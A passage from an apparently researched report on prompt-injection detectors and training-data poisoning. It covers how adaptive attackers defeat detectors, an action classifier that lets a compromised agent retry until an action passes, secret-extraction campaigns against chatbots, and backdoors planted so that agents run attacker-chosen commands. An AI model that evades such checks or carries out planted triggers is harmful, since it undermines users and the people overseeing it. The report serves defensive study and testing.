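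For each detector, the average rates at the four sizes overlapped within one standard deviation, so a few hundred more examples of the same kind didn't help. The experiment leaves open whether thousands more would help, or whether examples matched to the public prompts would work better, which Shire and Kim identify as a question for future work.

More training data did help Jacob and colleagues, who varied the total amount of attacks and harmless text. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, their detector's recall rose from 28.1% with 1,000 examples to 60.1% with 5,000, but only to 61.9% with 10,000 and 65.3% with 20,000. A larger model also helped. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 43.2% with DeBERTa and 94.8% with the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Their test did not concentrate on harmless security text, so a larger detector might still have the fault found with PIDS-Bench.

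Adding harmless examples to the training data can also reduce recall. When Jacob and colleagues added ordinary chat messages, false alarms on such messages fell considerably, but recall on text from applications fell from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold. A model provider that scans all its traffic probably needs the chat examples, but an application that scans only retrieved documents may not.

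### What to do when an alarm goes off

Blocking the input is the simplest response, but a false alarm then stops legitimate work. As with the chunks in an embedding search, the risk grows with the number of checks. If an agent makes k checks per task and false alarms are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

d = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 50 checks, a false-positive rate of 1% affects 39% of tasks, and a rate of 0.1% affects 5%.

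Removing only the suspicious passage lets the task continue, but the missing text may make the answer wrong. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that security tests usually check only whether the model carried out the injected instruction. A model that ignores the passage therefore passes, as does one that correctly treats it as data. If the passage was a quotation in a security report, a summary could omit the most important evidence. The software should therefore keep the original and tell the user that it removed something.

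Asking the user works only if the user pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. Frequent false alarms would probably make users even less careful, so the system should ask rarely and state exactly what action the agent would take.

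Reducing the agent's permissions limits the damage an attack can do while letting the agent keep working. It might still summarise a flagged page, for example, but lose the ability to send email until the user starts a new task. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise option. A separate model that cannot act reads the untrusted text and passes on only numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. A shopping agent can then receive a product review as two scores from 0 to 10, which leave no room for an instruction. The method is meant to run all the time, but a defender could also switch to it after an alarm. It would work poorly for tasks that depend on the exact wording of a text.

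A warning is even less disruptive. When Claude Code's injection detector flags a tool result, it adds a note that the agent should treat the text with suspicion and return to the user's request. This helps only if the agent follows the warning.

The table gives rough limits for an agent that makes 50 checks per task. The tolerable shares of affected tasks are judgements, and the false-positive rates follow from the formula above.

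| Response | Effect of a false alarm | Tolerable share of tasks affected | Highest false-positive rate per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the input and end the task | The user gets no result | 1% | 0.02% |
| Remove the passage | The result may be incomplete | 5% | 0.1% |
| Ask the user | The user has to stop and decide | 10% | 0.2% |
| Reduce permissions | Some actions become unavailable | 25% | 0.6% |
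| Warn the model | The agent may be too cautious | 50% | 1.4% |

A second check can make a sensitive detector usable. Claude Code also has a classifier that checks the agent's proposed actions for danger, whatever the cause. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. A slower second stage reviewed only the flagged actions and reduced the false-positive rate to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of only 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

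Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per check, about 18% of tasks with 50 checks would have at least one false alarm. Anthropic makes this tolerable by refusing only the proposed action and letting the agent look for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. Most false alarms therefore require only one extra attempt, but allowing retries also gives a compromised agent a few chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

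## Testing detectors against attackers who adapt

Most published recall figures come from attacks written before the test began. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed, change it and try again. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured the difference on seven AI agents that read web pages. When they replayed injections, mostly collected from real websites, 0.5% to 4% succeeded. When a program could revise each injection up to 63 times, 31% to 95% succeeded.

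The attack success rate on a fixed list can also be low because the list is old. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any detector placed in front of that model would have appeared to stop every attack. An automated search then found working injections for 75% of the same scenarios.

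Knowing how a detector works can be enough to defeat it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a detector that compares an input's wording with known attacks, using a public table of synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks. The developer then rewrote all 20 with synonyms missing from the table, and the detector caught none.

### What a sound test specifies

The tester first decides what the attacker knows. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence, since designs leak and many detectors are public. The attacker may also have access to the system's full weights, only the scores a model or detector assigns, or only the final output.

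Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to an injection. Attacks on a Llama 3.3 agent succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker had its description and code.

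A test must also specify what feedback the attacker gets and how many attempts they can make. An attacker who sees the detector's confidence score can tell whether a change helped even if the detector still flags the input, while one who sees only a refusal is closer to guessing. A test that stops after 10 attempts may miss an attack that takes 50.

An attack's success needs a definition that software can check, such as whether the agent sent a particular email. The agent completing the user's task is poor evidence that an attack failed. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, 194 attacks changed something in the application, and in 182 of these the agent also did what the user had asked. Automatic scoring can also mislead. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program got high scores by repeating a phrase until the model was likely to echo it, so those scores did not measure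 how well the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Finally, the tester runs harmless tasks through the same system at the same settings, with and without the defence, because a detector that stops every attack may do so by blocking everything. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the same comparison for defences that restrict an agent's permissions.

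Even a test that meets all these conditions can only reveal weaknesses. If the attacks fail, a better attacker may still succeed.

### Eight defences against an attacker with full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Three were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, a language model that answered yes or no, and a perplexity filter. The other five altered the prompt, paraphrased the untrusted text or retrained the agent's model. The attacker had the agent's and the detector's weights, and optimised a string to both steer the agent and get past the defence.

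Adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 9% on one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ProtectAI's classifier detected 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

The results for the perplexity filter suggest that the new attacks worked better because they were designed for the defence, not simply because they were stronger. On the Vicuna agent, an optimised attack that ignored the filter succeeded 24% of the time, while one designed to keep perplexity low succeeded 76% of the time. In most cases, the attack built for a particular defence also worked better against it than attacks built for the others.

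The test assumed an attacker with access to the model's weights, which few outsiders have for a commercial agent, and both models were small. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence separately and did not measure its effect on harmless tasks, so their results can't show which defence offers the best compromise between security and usefulness.

### Twelve defences, automated search and human attackers

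Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed without access to the weights. They tested twelve defences: three based on prompts, three based on training, four detectors, and two that rely on a secret check. Earlier reports had put attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but in the new tests the rates rose above 90% for most of them.

To attack the detectors, a search program used one language model to propose injections and another to rate, from 1 to 10, how close each came to succeeding. The program used earlier attempts and their ratings to write new ones, up to 800 per scenario, and had access to the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The median number of attempts covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

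| Detector | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI's model | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks. A threshold that most users could tolerate might remove much of its advantage. PIGuard had stopped every standard AgentDojo attack in Liu and colleagues' test of context-aware detection, but it failed 71% of the time against the search.

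The detectors helped more when the agent's model was harder to attack. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Prompt Guard made no difference, and the rate with ProtectAI's model was 81%. With only 80 scenarios, the six-point rise with ProtectAI's model could easily be chance, but the 26-point fall with PIGuard is probably real. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, which seems plausible, though they did not test it.

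More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The people had an advantage because many of them tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search.

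The competition also shows why it is better to judge a defence by whether anyone got past it, and after how many attempts, than by the share of submissions that succeeded. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with the detector Prompt Guard 2. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many probably resubmitted shortened versions of an attack that already worked.

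### Hundreds of rounds against a chatbot's secrets

A defence that survives a short campaign can fail in a longer one. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets in its system prompt and let another program try to extract them. The program sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies. Both the chatbot and the attacking program ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The program sent more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of them undefended.

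Each secret in a reply scored 0.3, the chatbot's assigned name 0.1, and each copied phrase of at least seven words 0.05. Deep and colleagues counted a defence as broken at a score of 0.9. Every defence in the table was still unbroken after 25 rounds, but all of them broke later.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening with text rules and a language model | 39 | About 390 |
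| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | About 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | About 840 |
| Stated priority of system over user | 247 | About 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 | About 2,770 |

The scores stayed near zero for most of the campaign, with occasional leaks of harmless phrases, and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A tester who saw 200 rounds with scores near zero would have had little warning of the jump.

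Deep and colleagues conclude that a filter on the chatbot's output held against attack. Their other defences failed separately but held up much better together, at least for 500 rounds. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks leaked something 23 times, with a top score of 0.1, too low for even one secret. Their conclusion that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke is therefore too strong.

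The order in the table is less certain, because Deep and colleagues apparently ran only one campaign for each defence that broke. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying defences. The test covered only users' typed attempts to extract secrets, so it is weak evidence about injections in web pages.

### Newer tests of detectors

The October 2026 test by Chen and colleagues more closely resembles a web agent's situation. They trained their own detector on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection, then placed it in front of an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page had been blocked. An attacking program revised each injection based on the agent's behavior. They ran the same 1,024 tasks with and without the detector.

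| Measure | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Mean attempts (64 if none succeeded) | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with their original injections, which is very good by the usual measure. But against 64 attempts it lowered the attack success rate by only nine points, and success on harmless tasks also fell by nearly seven points. It did more against attacks that had to change something in the application, lowering their success rate from 82% to 67%. In 14 cases the attacker's goal was met even though the detector blocked a page, sometimes because the goal was to disrupt the task.

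Training against an adapting attacker may produce stronger detectors. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, only training that searches for new attacks as it proceeds has given meaningful robustness. *WARD* (2026) applies this idea to web agents. An attacker looks for inputs near the detector's decision boundary, the detector trains on them, and the cycle repeats. WARD reduced attack success to 0% on one benchmark of attacks on agents. This is promising, but the benchmark used existing attacks, so the result doesn't show how WARD would fare against a search with hundreds of attempts.

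Tests called "adaptive" vary widely in strength. Chang and colleagues added known injection patterns to jailbreaks to confuse the language model in their detector, and none worked reliably. A search that learns from each failure would be a much stronger test. In another small test, *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that shortening 20 attacks defeated a detector that needs at least 100 tokens, but the complete set of detectors still caught all 20. This shows that some detectors can catch attacks that others miss. Because the attacker had adapted to only one detector, it doesn't show how well the set would work against someone who targets all of them.

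Attackers' strength also changes over time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models without separate detectors were less resistant to more capable attacking models. Of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, an earlier automated attack succeeded in two and the paper's own attack succeeded in six within 25 queries. Defenders should therefore repeat adaptive tests when stronger models become available, even if the detector has not changed.

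### The argument that perfect prevention is impossible

These experiments do not show whether a better model could one day resist every injection. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (June 2026) combine three results to argue that no model can guarantee this if it processes instructions and data in the same internal representation.

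The first is that a model cannot always tell from its internal representation whether text came from a trusted source. Let P be the distribution of representations for trusted text and Q the distribution for untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A distance of 0.9 gives an error rate of 5%. The key step is to show that the distributions overlap. For token embeddings this is easy, since the word "the" has the same embedding in an instruction and in a web page.

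Second, untrusted text enters the calculation that determines what the model does. Attention computes each internal state as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and it gives some weight to the untrusted ones. Without that weight, the model could not use a web page to answer a question about it.

The third concerns training. The same message can be written in endless ways, using different spellings or encodings for example, but developers can train and test on only a finite number of them. The proof uses a version outside that set. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat this version like the others, so good behaviour on the tested versions does not guarantee good behaviour on this one.

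Together, the results are meant to rule out what the paper calls semantic-faithful control, which requires decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool to depend only on the meaning of the untrusted text, not on its encoding. If two texts mean the same thing, the probability of each decision must be the same for both.

This is an odd definition of perfect prevention because it concerns whether a model's decisions depend only on meaning, not whether the model resists injections. A model that followed every injected instruction, however it was encoded, would meet the definition. A model could also resist every injection and still fail to meet it, if an unusual spelling raised its chance of refusing a harmless request from 1% to 2%. Even a sound proof about this property would not settle whether a model can resist all injections.

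The proof also has a gap, because its last step infers "the decision differs" from "training does not guarantee the same decision". A model that refuses all tool calls makes the same decision for every encoding, even if its training covered only a few. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a finite set of examples cannot certify a model's behaviour on all inputs. It doesn't rule out certifying that behaviour with other kinds of evidence, such as a mathematical analysis of the weights.

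The first result also needs an assumption. Beyond the embedding table, a token's representation also reflects its position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted representations still overlap there. They support this with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures how different two distributions are. But two distributions can be close by this measure without overlapping. Their behavioural test is no stronger as support. They tried five attacks on two models, and both models refused every time, with only the length and wording of the answers changing.

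By the paper's own account, three kinds of architecture escape the theorem:

- systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately and connect them only through a restricted interface
- models in which a fixed mask stops untrusted text from influencing control decisions
- systems in which an external program, following its own policy, authorises actions

Pant and colleagues also count ASIDE, a method that gives instructions and data different embeddings. This is harder to accept because they argue in the same paper that knowing where a token came from does not stop the token from affecting a decision, and that objection seems to apply to ASIDE too.

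For a separate detector, only the third result matters much. The software gives the detector only untrusted text, so it does not need to infer the text's source, and its verdict is supposed to depend on that text. But a trained detector has learned from only a finite number of attacks. The experiments are better evidence of how serious that limitation is than the theorem, which does not establish how hard the remaining attacks are to find.

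### Repeated attempts and the value of a filter

Even a rare success becomes likely if the attacker can keep trying. The calculation is the same as for false alarms over many checks. With n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A detector that stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked lowers the success rate per attempt to 0.2%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts then falls to 18%, but over 1,000 attempts it is about 86%.

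Repeated attempts with the same text are not independent. An average success rate of 2% might mean that one text in 50 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one of the 50 at random and sends it 100 times then has a 2% chance of success, while one who sends each text once is certain to succeed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found a milder version of this in a small open model. The best type of attack worked about half the time, so at least one of ten independent attempts would almost always succeed. An attacker who kept sending the same prompt had an estimated 93.6% chance of success within ten attempts.

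An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In Chen and colleagues' test without the detector, 4% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 28% of the time, but the adapting attacker succeeded 79% of the time. With the detector, the same calculation gives 10%, but the attacker succeeded 60% of the time. A defender who measures the success rate of single attempts and extrapolates as if attempts were independent may therefore badly underestimate an attacker who adapts.

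A filter can be useful without being perfect. It stops many attackers who copy an injection and never revise it, and such copying is common on the web. A filter also increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median in Nasr and colleagues' search rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. This increase matters much less to an attacker with an automated search than to one who writes each attempt by hand. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence.

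A filter may protect a system more by raising alarms than by blocking attacks. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and half of the failed attempts raise an alarm that ends the attacker's access. Each attempt then has a 49% chance of ending the campaign. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.49), or about 4%, compared with 87% for 100 uninterrupted attempts.

The software can also react to attempts that fall just short of an alarm. The tracker in *Beyond Pattern Matching* records near misses from each source. In a test by its developer, ten near misses led the tracker to block a later input that scored lower.

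Calculations and trackers of this kind assume that the defender can link an attacker's attempts and block the attacker. That is realistic for a customer with an account, but less so for the author of a web page, who can publish each attempt under a new address. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of a public detector, where nobody else sees the failures, and send only the version that works. Limiting attempts per account and keeping confidence scores private make it harder to practise on the real system, but neither helps once an attacker has a good copy of it.

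## How large training sets let in glitch tokens and planted triggers

Glitch tokens and planted triggers enter a model when the developer gathers text to build the vocabulary and train the model. Language models generally improve with more training text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 4,500 years to read that much.

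Carefully checked text is too scarce to fill a large training set. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) estimates that English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words and all books roughly 10 trillion. A billion people each typing 300 words a day would produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade. Web pages and social media conversations made up 77% of the training data for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and Wikipedia only 4%. Developers therefore depend on text from strangers, which they can check only with automatic filters.

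### How a username becomes a glitch token

Developers set the vocabulary before training, usually from a smaller sample of text. If the training text differs from that sample, some entries get little or no training.

"SolidGoldMagikarp" was a Reddit username. Byte-pair encoding gave it an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, so it must have been common in the text sample OpenAI used to build that vocabulary. Other developers later used the same vocabulary for models they trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed that the token was under-trained in two of these models, GPT-J and Phi-2, but did not confirm this for GPT-2.

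Cleaning the data can cause the same problem within one company. Suppose a username occurs 50,000 times in the vocabulary sample, nearly always in forum threads where people take turns counting upwards. If a developer later drops those threads to improve the training data, the username almost disappears from the data but stays in the vocabulary. Removing repeated text can have the same effect. In StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to one document that repeated a string of placeholder text. They suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count during byte-pair encoding.

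The table compares models that share a vocabulary, using Land and Bartolo's counts of confirmed tokens among the most suspicious 2%.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 175 of 993 |

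GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, the same public dataset used to build their vocabulary. OLMo used that vocabulary with different training data and had more than ten times as many confirmed glitch tokens. The models also differ in other ways, such as how their developers applied weight decay, but the mismatch between OLMo's vocabulary and its training data is the most likely reason for a gap this large.

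The direct remedy is to rebuild the tokenizer from the final, cleaned data or a representative sample of it. Land and Bartolo also recommend processing text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it, since even handling line endings differently can leave vocabulary entries unused. The developer has to rebuild the tokenizer before the main training run, because a new vocabulary would not match the embedding rows that an existing model has learned. A small trial run can reveal remaining problems while they are still easy to fix.

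Matching the data does not remove every bad entry. One of the tokens that failed in GPT-NeoX was "affidav", a leftover piece of "affidavit".

### Inferring training data from odd vocabulary entries

Common strings get their own entries in a model's vocabulary, so a public vocabulary is evidence about text that a company keeps private. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary of GPT-4o, which several later OpenAI models share. A panel of six experts labelled all Chinese entries longer than two characters and judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted. Of these, 459 came from online gambling and 219 from pornography. The panel's definition of pollution also covered "uncommon" and "useless" phrases, such as "free video", but gambling and pornography alone made up about 41% of the labelled entries. The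 polluted share was 1% in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models.

GPT-4o repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of the polluted phrases. Its older vocabulary has no entries for these phrases, so the model processes them as shorter tokens.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in GPT-4o's main training data but missing from the cleaner text used in later stages. OpenAI may instead have filtered them out after setting the vocabulary, as in the username example. Two observations favour the first explanation. A model given one polluted token tended to produce related ones, so it had apparently seen them together. Finke found that such tokens had unusually high norms in gpt-oss, whereas unused entries had very low ones.

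Zhang and colleagues then tried to estimate how much polluted text there was. Byte-pair encoding adds common strings first, so an entry's number i roughly gives its rank by frequency. They fitted the curve

F(i) = eᵃ iᵇ

to public datasets, where F is the frequency of entry i and a and b are constants. On mC4, a public collection of web text, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was of the right order but almost half too high.

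For GPT-4o they used entry 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. From the curve, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on pages that mention it, and estimated that those pages made up 0.5% of the Chinese text. To check this, they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and built a new vocabulary, in which the name became entry 181,497. The two entry numbers are close, but the Pile is mostly English, and 0.5% of a whole collection is not the same as 0.5% of its Chinese text.

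The name and a polite Chinese word for "hello", which is entry 188,633, have similar entry numbers, so they should be about equally common. The paper's report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often is misleading, because the formula it cites weights each entry by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

All these estimates describe the data sample used to build the vocabulary. If OpenAI cleaned its data afterwards, GPT-4o may have learned from much less of this material, but only OpenAI can check.

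### 250 poisoned documents

Glitch tokens cause failures because the model saw too few examples of them, while planted triggers work because a model can learn a rare string from surprisingly few examples. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share would be an enormous amount of text, so bigger datasets seemed to offer some protection.

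Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

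The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model was only meant to write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

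The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. In a collection of ten million documents, 250 would be 0.0025% of the total, and in a collection of a billion, 0.000025%. The experiments suggest that the two collections would be about equally exposed despite the hundredfold difference in these percentages.

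Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B with data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time.

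The experiments do not show whether the results hold for larger models or more complex behavior. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and writing gibberish is much simpler than carrying out a theft. Souly and colleagues themselves placed the documents in the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could. They also did not give the models the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

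In a smaller test of that last step, further training on German questions with English answers brought the language-switching trigger's success rate close to zero in Pythia. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know what that behaviour was.

### Why clean text does not dilute a trigger

A likely reason is that the trigger never occurs in the clean text. Billions of normal documents teach the model nothing about what should follow that string, so they do little to weaken the effect of the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Clean text still gives some weak protection, since the trigger slowly lost strength when the researchers continued training on clean data alone.

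Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a very small classifier that sorts points into two classes. An attacker moves a share π of one class by a distance α, the strength of the trigger, and gives those points the wrong label. If the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, the strength needed for a given success rate follows

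α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can also learn a new feature from the data, as modern networks do, the best feature turns out to be a detector for the trigger itself, and the requirement becomes

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Suppose the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same. Under the first formula, the trigger must then be about 4.5 times as strong, but under the second, only about 2.1 times. Feature learning therefore makes small poisoned shares much more effective. The theory still doesn't fully explain the experiments, because Souly and colleagues' largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and needed no stronger trigger.

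### Later tests of number, size and survival

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, through fine-tuning. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But the amount of harmless data varied only fourfold, so the results are weak evidence about very large datasets. The threshold was also many times higher than for GPT-3.5 Turbo's language switch, so no single threshold applies to every case, and 250 should not be treated as a safe limit.

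The most worrying result is that planted behaviour can survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path that might already exist on the victim's computer. The table shows how often an agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

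| Model size | Ordinary-looking path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. Before agent training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them, and their clean counterpart averaged 58.3%.

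At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They also tried rates down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the training data. It does show that a trigger can survive ordinary assistant training, and that larger models were more vulnerable within this range.

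Poison without a trigger may behave differently. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival. Instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but less than 15% in one with 709 million. General chat training may weaken this kind of poison because it affects how a model compares companies, whereas it never includes a secret trigger.

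### How planted text reaches the training data

Graf and colleagues also estimated whether text posted in public comment sections would survive the route into a training set. They simulated the posts on stored copies of web pages, so no live site was affected. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for rules, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the data is therefore

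0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. An attacker who picked only pages with comment sections would need far fewer. The rate is an estimate for one set of filters, and stricter filters could lower it considerably. Text in advertisements hardly ever reached the data because the extraction software does not capture it.

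### The argument that large models cannot be secure

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the problem is fundamental, and that a model cannot be both highly accurate and secure if it learns from large amounts of unverified text. They make three assumptions about the training data and the model:

- The text comes from many users, some of them malicious, and the developer cannot tell who they are.
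- The model has a huge number of parameters and memorises much of its data.
- Honest users differ widely in what they write, so a malicious contribution does not stand out.

The mathematical core concerns averages. Training repeatedly computes how each user's text would change the model and averages these changes, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask how accurately anyone can estimate the average of the honest users alone. Suppose there are N users, f of whom are malicious, and each contributes a vector of length at most Δ. No method can then guarantee a squared error of at most

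f² Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

The proof uses a set of contributions with two possible explanations. One of ten users is malicious, and nine users contribute −1 while one contributes +1. If the user who contributed +1 is malicious, the honest average is −1. If one of the other nine is malicious, the honest average is −7/9, or about −0.78. The developer sees the same ten numbers either way, so any estimate of the honest average must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases.

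El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof is sound, but their numerical example can make the error seem larger than it is. They calculate that the squared error can reach a million if one user in 1,000 is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters. This assumes that Δ² is also about a trillion. The error then has a length of about 1,000, which is 0.1% of the million that honest contributions can reach. It could still do harm if the attacker concentrated it in one direction.

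The experiments fit the theorem well in one respect. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with various shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

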